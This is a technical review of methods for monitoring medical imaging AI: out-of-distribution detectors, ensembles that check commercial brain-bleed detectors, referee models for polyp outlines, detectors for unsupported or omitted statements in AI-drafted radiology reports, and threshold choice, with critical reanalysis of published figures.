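Out-of-distribution detection is most useful when an unusual image almost guarantees a wrong output, most clearly when the scan shows the wrong body part. González and colleagues tested their lung model on CT scans taken for spleen and colon examinations. At its usual threshold, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 7% of the spleen scans and none of the colon scans. Softmax confidence accepted 85% and 81%, respectively.

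A hospital's image archive can send a scan to the wrong software. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) designed a detector for this problem in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*. The detector uses a random forest trained on the segmentation network's features around each supposed tumour, rather than measuring distance. It can learn from as few as 20 lung cancer scans and 20 scans that the network should not receive.

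The detector's AUROC was above 0.99 for scans showing kidney cancer or a healthy pancreas. It was above 0.93 for chest scans of patients with a blocked lung artery or a negative Covid-19 test, which are harder to distinguish from lung cancer scans. A detector trained on expected mistakes may miss unexpected ones, but a combination of detectors scored above 0.94 on two kinds of scan it had not trained on, from patients with Covid-19 or breast cancer.

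*FRODO* (2019) used the Mahalanobis distance to reject side views and images of other body parts sent to a model for frontal chest X-rays. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* shows what can happen without such a check: a chest model returned "No finding" for an image of a foot. The image's distance was 71.65, above the limit of 55.56. A check based on softmax confidence would also have rejected the image, but one based on entropy would not.

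Features can also reveal an unusual scanning protocol. When Woodland and colleagues plotted their liver training scans, 26 scans from one public collection lay far from the rest. A physician judged these scans to be low-resolution, and they were the only ones in that collection with a different ratio of dimensions. Subtler faults are harder to find. When González and colleagues added artefacts such as noise and ghosting to familiar scans, their detector accepted 45% of them.

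The evidence for implants is weaker. An earlier liver model described by Woodland and colleagues produced clinically acceptable outlines in 96% of test cases, but did badly on two scans showing a stent and a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, neither of which had appeared in training. This suggests that detecting unfamiliar objects could be valuable, but the best layers in Anthony and Kamnitsas's pacemaker study reached a detection AUROC of only about 0.76. If the distances follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 20% of ordinary X-rays would still miss more than 40% of the pacemakers. They also did not test whether the pacemakers caused wrong diagnoses.

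Rectal coils, another unfamiliar object, caused severe failures in Zenk's prostate task. Even so, the Mahalanobis distance had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with outline quality in that task, compared with 0.70 for the same network's average entropy.

Even when a scan's distance from the training data is too noisy to judge that scan alone, the average distance over many scans can show that a hospital's scans have changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) combines out-of-distribution detection with a method from manufacturing that raises an alarm when a measurement drifts outside its normal range. If a new scanner setting increased the typical distance by half a standard deviation, the change would be unremarkable for one scan, but it would shift the average of 100 independent scans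 by five standard errors. The alarm would not show whether the model had become less accurate, so staff would have to check a sample of its outputs against expert readings.

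## Checking a commercial product with independent models

A hospital that buys an AI product for finding brain bleeds on CT usually gets a yes or no for each scan, sometimes with the suspicious slices marked, so it can't compute scores that need access to the model's internals. Some products also give a probability, as did three of the four that *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) tested at a hospital in Seoul. The fourth gave only a yes or no.

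The hospital can still run other models on the same scan and compare their outputs with the product's. This works on the same principle as checking agreement among versions of one model, but the comparison models come from outside the product, and the hospital cannot know how closely they resemble it.

### Five models that check one product

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe a system of this kind, the Ensembled Monitoring Model. It checks products that look for intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. The researchers trained five networks of different designs and depths on 18,370 head CT scans from a public competition. Each network reads the scan separately and answers yes or no, without access to the product's answer. Then

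agreement = (number of the five models that give the same answer as the product) ÷ 5

Each result falls into one of three groups based on the level of agreement, with cut-offs that depend on the product's answer. Fang and colleagues chose the cut-offs with radiologists' advice, after looking at how often the product was right at each level of agreement.

| Product's answer | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
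| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | 0 agree |

"Similar" means about as reliable as the product's answers usually are. A positive result gets a warning if at least three of the five models disagree with it, but a negative result gets one only if all five find a bleed. If four models find a bleed that the product missed, the radiologist sees no warning. The stricter rule for negative results limits false alarms, since most scans in practice are negative.

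### The errors that all five models shared

The test used 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of them with a bleed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the main product tested. According to the May 2025 preprint, published in *npj Digital Medicine* five months later, the product was right on 1,479 scans where all the models agreed and 848 where at least one disagreed. It was wrong on 138 scans where all the models agreed and 454 where at least one disagreed.

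Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* stresses that the monitor missed an error in only 4% of cases. The 138 scans with missed errors are under 5% of the total, but they are 23% of the product's 592 errors. The percentage of all scans is a poor measure of the monitor because it depends mainly on how often the product errs. If the product were wrong on 2% of scans, a monitor that always agreed with it would miss every error and still fail in only 2% of cases.

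The preprint also splits each count into positive and negative without defining either term. They must refer to the product's answer, because the counts add up to 1,315 scans with a bleed and 1,604 without only if they are read that way.

| Product's answer | Models | Product right | Product wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bleed | All five agreed | 632 | 21 |
| Bleed | At least one disagreed | 151 | 39 |
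| No bleed | All five agreed | 847 | 117 |
| No bleed | At least one disagreed | 697 | 415 |

The product missed 532 bleeds, and all five models also missed 117 of them (22%). A radiologist would have seen those 117 negative results labeled "increased confidence". When Fang and colleagues looked at the scans that the product and all five models got wrong, they found mostly very faint bleeds or features that looked like blood, such as calcium deposits.

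Missing 532 of 1,315 bleeds (40%) is a poor result for a cleared product. The four products in the Seoul study missed between 8% and 15%. The choice of patients and scans probably explains part of the difference, since the Seoul study excluded follow-up scans, scans with heavy artefacts, and patients with surgical clips or drains.

Negative results are still more reliable when there is full agreement. If 15% of scans show a bleed, the counts imply that 6.9% of all the product's negative results are missed bleeds, compared with 2.9% of those with full agreement. That reduction is useful, but 2.9% is a high rate of missed bleeds for results marked as especially trustworthy.

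### Why flags on negative results lose value when bleeds are rare

Of the test scans, 45% showed a bleed, far more than in most clinics. Fang and colleagues therefore resampled the scans to imitate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a bleed. They assumed that a radiologist who rechecks a flagged scan always gets it right, and calculated how much this would raise the product's accuracy relative to its starting level. A false alarm is a flag on a scan that the product had read correctly.

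| Share of scans with a bleed | Flags on positive results: gain | False alarms | Flags on negative results: gain | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that flags on positive results are worthwhile in all three settings, but flags on negative results are worthwhile only at 30%. For negative results, the gain and the false alarms are about equal at 15%, and the false alarms are more than three times as large as the gain at 5%.

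However, the gains and the false alarms are percentages of different totals. Each gain is a percentage of the product's correct answers of that type, while the false-alarm figures fit the other published numbers only if they are percentages of all scans. To make them comparable, the next table converts both into estimated numbers of scans for 10,000 patients, rounded to the nearest five.

| Share of scans with a bleed | False positives flagged | Correct positives flagged | Missed bleeds flagged | Correct negatives flagged |
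| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 85 of 260 | 90 | 230 of 1,215 | 110 |
| 15% | 100 of 320 | 45 | 115 of 605 | 130 |
| 5% | 115 of 355 | 15 | 40 of 200 | 140 |

The monitor flags about a third of the product's false positives and 19% of its missed bleeds, regardless of how common bleeds are. As bleeds become rarer, a flag on a negative result is less likely to be right, because there are fewer missed bleeds to find and more patients without a bleed who can cause false alarms. Flags on positive results become more reliable, since more of those results are wrong. When 5% of patients have a bleed, more than half of the product's positive results are wrong, so a flag on one is usually justified.

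Whether flagging negative results is worthwhile at 5% depends on how much weight a missed bleed gets. A radiologist who rechecked the 180 flagged negatives would find about 40 bleeds, more than one in five. Accuracy gives a missed bleed the same weight as a wrongly reported one, and comparing accuracy with the false-alarm rate treats an unnecessary second look as equally serious. Few emergency doctors would agree with that weighting. The flags would add fewer than 40 detections, though, because radiologists read these scans anyway and would have found some of the bleeds without a flag. The study did not measure how many, because no radiologist used the flags.

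The cut-off matters more than the share of patients with a bleed. If the monitor flagged every negative result unless all five models agreed with it, it would catch 78% of the missed bleeds instead of 19%, but would also flag 45% of the correct negatives. With bleeds in 15% of scans, it would catch roughly 470 missed bleeds and raise roughly 3,700 false alarms per 10,000 patients. A warning when four of the five models find a bleed would fall between these extremes.

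A hospital also has to know which setting it is in. Stanford Medicine associates the net gain from flags on negative results with emergency departments, but in 8,935 scans that Stanford reviewed in 2024, bleeds appeared in 6.5% of emergency scans, 9.1% of outpatient scans and 34.8% of inpatient scans. By the researchers' own criterion, flags on negative results would be worthwhile on the wards but not in the emergency department.

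### One referee for polyp outlines

A monitor can also be a single second model, which *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, from September 2026, calls a referee. The referee and the monitored model each outline the polyp in a colonoscopy image, and the Dice score between their outlines is the quality score. Because the method compares only finished outlines, it would work with a closed product.

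The main model was a small, fast network trained on 700 images. The test images all showed a polyp and came from four other collections. The study compared four referees. One was a twin, with the same design and training as the main model but a different random start. SegFormer and UNet++ had different designs but trained on the same collection as the main model. The fourth, MedSAM, is a large pretrained network that needs a box drawn around the object it will outline. The researchers took this box from the main model's outline.

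| Referee | Failure AUROC, 1,223 images | Failure AUROC, both outlines present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SegFormer | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| UNet++ | 0.938 | Not reported |
| Twin of the main model | 0.923 | 0.783 |
| MedSAM | 0.863 | Not reported |

The first column makes the independent models look better than they are because most of the failures were blank outlines. The main model marked nothing on 177 of the 236 images where it failed. The researchers set the agreement to 0 where either outline was blank, so these 177 failures automatically got the worst possible score. A hospital can find blank outlines without an independent model. A rule that flags only blank outlines would have a failure AUROC of ½ × (1 + 177 ÷ 236) = 0.875, which is better than MedSAM's.

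At its best threshold, MedSAM did no more than this rule, flagging the 177 blank outlines and none of the other 59 failures. It had the least similar design of the four checking models, but the box gave it the location to outline, so it tended to repeat the main model's location errors. A monitor is much less useful if it receives the product's output before producing its own.

SegFormer did better. The published rates imply that at its best threshold it caught 34 of the 59 non-blank failures and raised 66 false alarms. In one of the 25 failures it missed, the two models' outlines have a Dice score of 0.793 with each other, but the main model's outline scores only 0.467 against the expert's. The researchers chose the threshold on the same images used to measure its performance, so results in a hospital would probably be somewhat worse.

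Scoring two blank outlines as 0 would be impractical in a real examination, because most frames of a colonoscopy show no polyp. On 25 images in the test collections, the main model and SegFormer both missed the polyp entirely. These are the most serious failures in the collections for a patient, but the researchers removed them before the analysis, reasoning that they could not show how well agreement separates good outlines from bad.

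These images also show the benefit of checking with a different design. Before the exclusion, the main model's output was blank on 202 images. SegFormer's output was also blank on 25 of those (12%), and the twin's on at least 130 (64%). The twin was the same network trained on the same images, and starting from different random values did little to change which polyps it missed.

### Three programs for the hippocampus

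*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* combines three existing, separately developed programs. InnerEye and FastSurfer are neural networks, while HippoSeg fits outlines from a library of expert-labelled scans to the new scan. The programs also drew on different patients. HippoSeg's library includes people with epilepsy, and the training data for the other two included people with Alzheimer's disease.

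Averaging the three programs' probabilities gives one outline, and the uncertainty score is the entropy of that average in and just around the outlined region. An outline counted as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.82, or if its surface was more than 2.5 mm from the expert's, ignoring the largest 5% of distances. With the Dice definition, the score flagged 91.7% of failures, and 44.2% of the outlines it flagged were failures. The researchers project that a clinician would have to inspect 35 outlines per 100 scans, about 15 of them failures and 20 false alarms.

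That is far more work than the brain-bleed monitor creates, which flags 3% to 5% of scans in the settings above, but the hippocampus score also finds most of the failures, while the monitor finds a fifth. Much of this difference comes from where each team set its threshold. Whether 20 false alarms are acceptable depends on the alternative. Reviewing flagged outlines takes less time than outlining every hippocampus by hand, but it is extra work for a clinic that now accepts every automatic outline.

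The estimate of 91.7% is uncertain because the test probably contained only about a dozen failures. Experts had outlined the hippocampi of only 59 patients, and the researchers set aside 30% of the outlines to choose thresholds. They also chose a separate threshold for each of three patient groups, using only about five outlines for the eight patients with epilepsy.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about commercial products. The researchers changed the programs' code to save probabilities, which a hospital cannot do with closed software. They also tested the score on the three programs' combined outline, so the result does not show how well two programs would detect the errors of a third. With only the finished outlines, a hospital could still count votes for each voxel or compute pairwise Dice, but it would lose some detail.

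### Why separately built models fail on the same scans

Some scans are hard for any model. In the brain-bleed study, 22% of the bleeds that the product missed were also missed by all five models, and by the estimate above, about 19% were found by all five. If each model independently had a 50% chance of finding each of these bleeds, both figures would be about 3%. Changing the models' accuracy would raise one figure and lower the other, so both can be this high only if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same scans.

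For bleeds, the main reason is size. In a subset of 281 scans that Fang and colleagues labelled in detail, bleed volume was the strongest predictor of full agreement on a positive result. Similarly, the commercial products in Seoul each missed between 17% and 35% of small bleeds but none of the large ones, and the typical bleed a product detected was at least 20 times as large as the typical one it missed.

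A shared weakness of this kind makes errors overlap even if the models have nothing else in common. Suppose half of all bleeds are small, and two products each miss 30% of the small ones and none of the large ones. Each product then misses 15% of bleeds overall. If their errors were unrelated, both products would miss the same 2.25% of bleeds (0.15 × 0.15). But all the errors fall among the small bleeds, so both miss the same 4.5% (0.5 × 0.30 × 0.30). The second product therefore misses 30% of the bleeds that the first one missed, although its overall miss rate is 15%.

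Models built on the same pretrained network tend to fail together, and hard images alone do not explain why. Choi and colleagues adjusted for how hard each image was, but this did not remove the extra similarity in how these models' Dice scores varied from image to image. Related versions of a pretrained network were also more alike than unrelated ones. Even among networks trained from scratch, which share no pretraining, those with the same design had more similar results than those with different designs.

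The overlap also depends on the task. Between models built on different pretrained networks, the average correlation of Dice scores was 0.675 for polyps but only 0.230 for the optic disc. A second model is therefore a weaker check on polyp outlines than on optic disc outlines, even if its developers take the same care to make it different.

With a commercial product, the hospital cannot measure most of these causes in advance. Fang and colleagues do not know whether the FDA-cleared product was trained on the same public scans as their monitor. In their second test, on an open-source model, they ruled this out by training the model on half of the scans and the monitor on the other half. Results were similar in both tests, which suggests that shared training scans were not the main problem.

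The radiologist is not a fully independent check either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from breast screening that lesions hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. It proposes an audit that records the clinician's and the model's errors on the same cases and measures how far they overlap. A hospital could audit a product and its monitor in the same way, measuring the share of the product's errors on which the monitor fully agreed. That share was 23% in the Stanford test.

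### What a monitor demands of a hospital

The largest requirement is labelled scans. Fang and colleagues found that their monitor improved with more training scans up to about 10,000. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that gains level off at a quarter of the full set, or about 4,600 scans. Ordinary hospital scans would also contain fewer bleeds than the public collection, where 41% of scans showed one, compared with 16.7% at Stanford. Matching the number of bleeds in 10,000 of the public scans would take about 25,000 Stanford scans, more than a year's worth at the rate of the 2024 review.

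Using the public collection avoids that wait, but its licence covers only academic and non-commercial use, so a hospital would need to check whether it permits routine monitoring. Each monitor also covers only one finding, so a department with products for bleeds, lung nodules and fractures would need three, each with its own training scans, cut-offs and test. Four or five models per monitor worked best for bleeds, and the researchers trained theirs on a server with four large graphics cards.

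The cut-offs also need to be checked locally. Fang and colleagues derived them from one product's accuracy at each level of agreement, so a new version of the product could make them wrong. Vendors of closed software can change a model without explaining how. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* predicts that repeated audits will be hardest where such updates are frequent.

The monitor may also work less well for some patients. The policy brief reports differences by sex, age and race, and suggests that some groups were too rare in the training scans, so a hospital would have to test each group separately. Few hospitals can do all this, so Fang and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring vendors to provide for monitoring as a condition of deployment, with an independent body overseeing the monitoring.

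A cheaper system compares the product's results with the radiologist's final report. *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)* describes one that Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues built for a brain-bleed detection product. They used ready-made parts: a receiver for the product's results, a database, software that interprets the reports, and a program that calculates the statistics. In nine months the system processed about 16,000 scans from 18 hospitals. Because it needs the final report, it cannot warn radiologists while they are reading a scan, but it can show that the product has become less accurate, and staff can review the cases where the product and the report differ.

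Shared errors are again a problem with the report interpreter, which uses five small language models and accepts an answer when at least three agree. Agreement between individual models, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.14 to 0.78, and the team removed the weakest models. Four of the original five belong to the Llama family, so they could form a majority by themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of tests, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This was more common between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models.

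Staff can correct a misread report by reading it themselves. But if the radiologist and the product both miss a bleed, the report matches the product's negative result, so the system counts that result as correct and rereading the report doesn't reveal the error.

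## Finding unsupported statements in AI-written reports

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, can draft radiology reports. A chest X-ray report may make a dozen claims about the lungs, heart, bones and tubes, whereas a product that looks for brain bleeds makes one claim per scan. Any of the report's claims can be wrong, and the report can also leave out a finding, so a radiologist cannot tell from a single score for the whole report what to correct.

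AI-written reports often contain errors. In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) found that even high-performing models could get about 40% of their sentences wrong. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) cite an evaluation in which radiologists found clinically significant errors in the AI draft but not in the human report in 22.8% of cases.

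### The probability of a word and the probability of a finding

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, but these probabilities are an unreliable confidence score for a finding because the same finding can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to fluid around the left lung, split evenly between "small left effusion", "blunting of the left costophrenic angle" and "fluid at the left base". Each phrase then has a probability of only 30%. A stock phrase such as "no pneumothorax" can have a high probability simply because many reports contain it.

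Word probabilities still carry some information. In *ReXTrust*, Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured a failure AUROC of 0.74 for word entropy, well below that of the best methods they tried.

### Counting how often a finding recurs

Another approach is to have the model write several reports on the same image and see which findings recur. Suppose a draft mentions a pleural effusion and a rib fracture. The model then writes five more reports at a higher temperature, a setting that makes its wording and content more random. Four of them mention an effusion and one mentions a fracture:

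support for the effusion = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

support for the fracture = 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2

If a statement needs support of at least 0.5, the software accepts the statement about the effusion and flags the one about the fracture. The four reports may each word the effusion differently, so a second language model usually counts matching statements by meaning.

The 0.8 measures how consistently the model reports an effusion, not the probability that the patient has one. A model that consistently mistakes a raised diaphragm for fluid will repeat the error in all five reports, while a real but faint fracture might appear in only one.

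RadFlag works this way with ten extra reports. It flags a sentence from the report generator MedVersa if fewer than six of them support it, and a sentence from another generator, RaDialog, if fewer than four do. On 208 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, it caught 28% of MedVersa's wrong sentences, and 73% of its flags were correct. For RaDialog, the figures were 24% and 71%.

Zhang and colleagues sorted MedVersa's sentences by subject but did not grade errors by clinical severity. Two column headings in their breakdown appear to be swapped, because the categories add up to the published totals only if the headings are exchanged. The table uses the corrected counts.

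| Subject | Wrong sentences | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tubes and devices | 141 | 54 (38%) | 9 |
| Heart and mediastinum | 134 | 34 (25%) | 14 |
| Lungs | 123 | 24 (20%) | 15 |
| Pleura | 72 | 9 (13%) | 7 |
| Bones | 11 | 7 (64%) | 0 |
| Other | 41 | 19 (46%) | 9 |

RadFlag did worst on the pleura, the category that includes pneumothorax and effusion. One reason may be that it counts "no pneumothorax" as supported by any report that does not mention a pneumothorax, since radiologists often leave out normal findings. If a model misses a pneumothorax every time, RadFlag therefore counts its false denial as fully supported.

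A system can also reject a whole report if it has too many flags. The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flags averaged 4.2 wrong sentences, while the 151 accepted reports still averaged 1.9. GPT-4 both counted the support and decided which sentences were wrong, which may make the results look better than they are. It agreed with clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences.

Later methods vary the comparison. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) scores whole reports and single sentences. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses similarity between sampled answers to decide when to withhold a whole report.

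### Consistent answers to questions about images

The same idea works for a single question about an image. In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) put each question 15 times to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both since superseded. The models grouped their own answers by meaning, and the score was the entropy of the groups. The formula is the same as for a classifier, except that it uses each group's share of the answers instead of a class probability, and base-10 logarithms.

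If four of five answers to "Is there an effusion?" are yes, the entropy is 0.22, which is below the study's stricter limit of 0.3. The entropy is also 0.22 if only one of five answers to "Is there a fracture?" is yes, because the score measures how consistent the answers are, whichever answer is in the majority.

With the limit at 0.3, GPT-4o answered 334 of 706 questions, and its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%. But 294 of those 334 questions asked only for the type of scan, the imaging plane or the organ, which a radiologist already knows. Of the 706 questions, 331 asked for an abnormality or a diagnosis. GPT-4o answered 40 of these and got 18 right (45%), compared with 26% when it answered all 331.

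The method can pass wrong answers if they are consistent. When GPT-4.1 answered 125 questions about abnormalities, 31 answers were consistent enough to pass, but only 3 of those were right. The check cost about $0.72 per question, mostly for comparing the answers with one another.

### Reading the model's internal activity

ReXTrust is a detector trained on the internal activity of the report generator, MedVersa. For each word MedVersa generates, one of its middle layers produces 4,096 numbers. ReXTrust uses the numbers for all the words in a statement to estimate the probability that the statement is wrong. Hardy and colleagues trained it on 1,923 MIMIC-CXR studies and tested it on 424 studies from other patients. Its failure AUROC was 0.875, compared with 0.800 for RadFlag. Combining the two detectors raised the AUROC to 0.882.

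Hardy and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade each finding by clinical severity. For findings that would need emergency treatment or other clinical action, failure AUROC was 0.896. A clinician who checked 60 of the grades moved 8 of the 30 less serious findings into the serious group and moved none the other way, so GPT-4o tended to grade too mildly. The detector was also weaker on statements about pneumothorax than its average suggests. Even when only its most confident scores were counted, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors caught, was 0.62 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.84 for pleural effusion.

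A detector of this kind needs access to the generator's internals and may not work on another generator. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a version of ReXTrust on one generator, MAIRA-2, and tested it on another, CheXagent. Failure AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.41, and the detector flagged none of the wrong sentences.

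Their own verifier uses only the text of the report and the clinical details, such as the reason for the scan. It reached 0.83 to 0.84 on MAIRA-2 and 0.73 to 0.75 on CheXagent. These results are surprisingly good without the X-ray, so the verifier must have learned which kinds of statement tend to be wrong. If two patients have the same clinical details and the same draft report, it gives both the same score, even if only one has the effusion the draft describes.

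A high AUROC is weak evidence that a checker has used the patient's data. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues showed this for verifiers that check AI statements against a radiologist's report and a cited reference text. A simple baseline that never received the radiologist's report reached an AUROC of 0.966. They recommend testing the same statement and citation with two patients' reports, one that supports the statement and one that contradicts it. The baseline scores exactly 50% on such pairs, while verifiers trained on contradicted examples scored 90% to 93%. These verifiers need a finished radiologist's report, so they cannot check a first draft, but the paired test would also suit image-based checkers.

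### Checking each statement against the image

A second model can check whether each reported finding appears in the image. Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, trained such a model on real reports in which they had altered the findings or their locations. Its scores for generated reports had a concordance of 0.997 with scores based on the correct answers. This measures how closely the scores agree, not the share of wrong sentences caught. Training on artificial errors also carries the risk already seen with artificially damaged masks.

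*CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) also corrects the report. The system splits the report into claims and runs an image classifier for 14 labels, such as pneumothorax or "no finding". A language model writes a short program that compares the claims with the classifier's results, and a second language model rewrites the report without the unsupported claims. On 4,145 images from CheXpert Plus, precision for reports by MedGemma, an open medical model, rose from 19.2% to 46.8%.

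Most of that rise comes from the "no finding" label, which applies to 3,210 of the images and appears far more often in the corrected reports. Judging by the published figures, without that label precision rose from about 15% to 22%, while the share of true findings and devices that the reports mentioned fell from 46% to 34%. The next table shows the results for four findings as approximate numbers of reports.

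| Finding | Images with the finding | Correct mentions, before and after | False mentions, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | 101 | 32, 15 | 345, 30 |
| Pleural effusion | 444 | 196, 99 | 920, 165 |
| Enlarged heart | 188 | 100, 66 | 720, 220 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 241 | 47, 29 | 370, 60 |

The system removed more than 90% of the false pneumothorax claims, but also about half of the true ones. That may be acceptable if the software only flags doubtful claims, because a radiologist can then check the image and keep the true ones. If the software deletes them automatically, true findings will be missing from the report without anyone knowing.

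Guo and colleagues used labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports as the correct answers, and no radiologist reviewed the corrected reports. Their image classifier was also trained on labels from the same collection, so it may do worse at another hospital.

Few of these studies measure clinical severity. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark for chest X-ray models, grades errors from 1 (no clinical impact) to 3 (wrong treatment or a missed finding). Its automatic grades were within one level of human grades in 97.1% of 175 samples. This means little on a three-level scale, because grading every sample 2 would score 100%. The benchmark also needs the correct labels, so a hospital could not use it to check new reports.

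### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest score to obtain is the model's own stated confidence, such as "90% sure". *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) tested this score on medical image questions with three families of models. Models in all three were overconfident, and neither larger models nor different prompts solved the problem. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on labelled cases, consistently reduced calibration error more than changing the prompt did. But like temperature scaling, it does not make the score better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

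Additional training can improve both calibration and discrimination between right and wrong answers. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models, cutting calibration error by at least 60% and improving discrimination by at least 26%. To measure how far a model relied on the image, they showed it questions with and without the image, and with intact or altered text, and used the results as part of the training signal.

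*Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) argues against training a model to answer and state its confidence at the same time, because this can interfere with learning the answers and push confidence towards 0 or 100%. Its method, DualRead, leaves the trained model unchanged and estimates confidence from the model's internal activity before and after the answer. DualRead beat stated confidence on calibration and discrimination. The paper also introduces a test of whether confidence changes when the relevant visual evidence changes, which addresses the same weakness as the paired reports of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues.

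All three studies used questions with a single answer. A report would need a separate confidence for each claim, and the studies do not show that the gains would carry over to reports.

### Findings the report leaves out

The scores above apply only to sentences the model wrote, so they cannot flag a finding it left out. If the draft in the earlier example omits a pneumothorax, the effusion and the fracture still get their scores, but no score shows that the pneumothorax is missing.

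Radiologists' own reports can omit findings. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) compared the original reports for CheXpert images with radiologists' new readings of the same images. Omissions were most common for an enlarged heart, which the original report did not mention in 43.8% of the cases where at least one of two radiologists judged it probably or definitely present. Tests that use such reports as the reference standard can count a correct statement as an error, and they miss any finding that both the AI draft and the radiologist's report omit.

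To find omissions, software needs its own list of what the image shows. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, build one with two vision-language models. One answers two opposite questions about each of 69 findings: whether it is present, and whether the chest is free of it. Averaging the two cancels out a tendency to answer yes to everything. The other model writes five free descriptions of the image. The belief in a finding is the larger of the averaged answer and the share of descriptions that mention it. Each finding then contributes to the report's score, before weighting, as follows:

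- belief − 0.75 if the report states the finding
- 0.25 − belief if the report denies it
- 0 if the report does not mention it

If four of the five descriptions mention an effusion and the belief is 0.8, a report gains 0.05 for stating the effusion, gets 0 for omitting it and loses 0.55 for denying it. RadRef gives more weight to findings relevant to the reason for the scan and divides the total by the best score possible for that image, so an omission lowers the report's score, though the reduction can be tiny. In one real case, a draft by MAIRA-2 omitted an effusion with a belief of 0.80 and scored 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the radiologist's report. The effusion accounted for only 0.01 of that difference.

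Schwartz and colleagues tested whether RadRef can rank reports on the same image by their number of omissions. In an existing set of 200 reports, it agreed with radiologists on 70.2% of the pairs that it could rank. In a new study of 100 images, its rank correlation with two radiologists was 0.295, compared with 0.386 between the radiologists. Across the 100 AI-written reports in that study, RadRef agreed with one radiologist on 64.1% of pairs and with the other on 53.0%, which was not clearly better than chance. RadRef can be used to compare reports or monitor a generator, but the tests do not show what share of individual omissions it would catch.

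Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, describe a checker that names the missing finding. An image classifier scores nine findings, and a small language model flags any high-scoring finding that the report does not affirm. The test paired each report with one set of scores that agreed with it and one that did not, so a checker that used only the report or only the scores could get just 50% right. The language model got 98.5% right overall and 97.4% where the report omitted or denied a high-scoring finding. A simple keyword rule did just as well on those cases, with 98.2%.

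Detecting that a report does not mention an effusion is evidently easier than detecting the effusion in the image. The scores in the test came from other patients' images, and a flag counted as correct if it matched the score, whether or not the classifier was right. In a clinic, the checker would find an omission only if the classifier had detected what the report's writer missed, and both may well miss the same faint findings. The main test also had no cases of pneumothorax.

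*VICCA* (2025) instead generates an X-ray from the written report and compares it with the real one. If the report omits an effusion, the generated image should lack it too. In the published examples, images generated from the correct report looked much more like the original than those generated from an unrelated report, but a single missing finding would be far harder to see.

Human review is also unreliable. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied AI-written clinical notes, not imaging reports, and its best automatic checkers caught 24.6% to 36.9% of omissions. It cites one experiment in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, and another in which clinicians found 50.4% with the source document beside them.

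## Setting the rejection threshold

The threshold turns a quality score into a rule, and two hospitals with the same model and the same score may need different thresholds.

### Choosing a target

A hospital can start from any of three targets:

- a maximum error rate among the accepted cases, such as 2%
- a minimum share of the errors caught, such as 90%
- the number of cases staff have time to review, such as 200 a week

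One threshold fixes all three numbers, so a hospital that chooses a value for one number has to accept the resulting values of the other two. If 200 reviews a week catch only half of the errors, moving the threshold to catch more will require more reading time.

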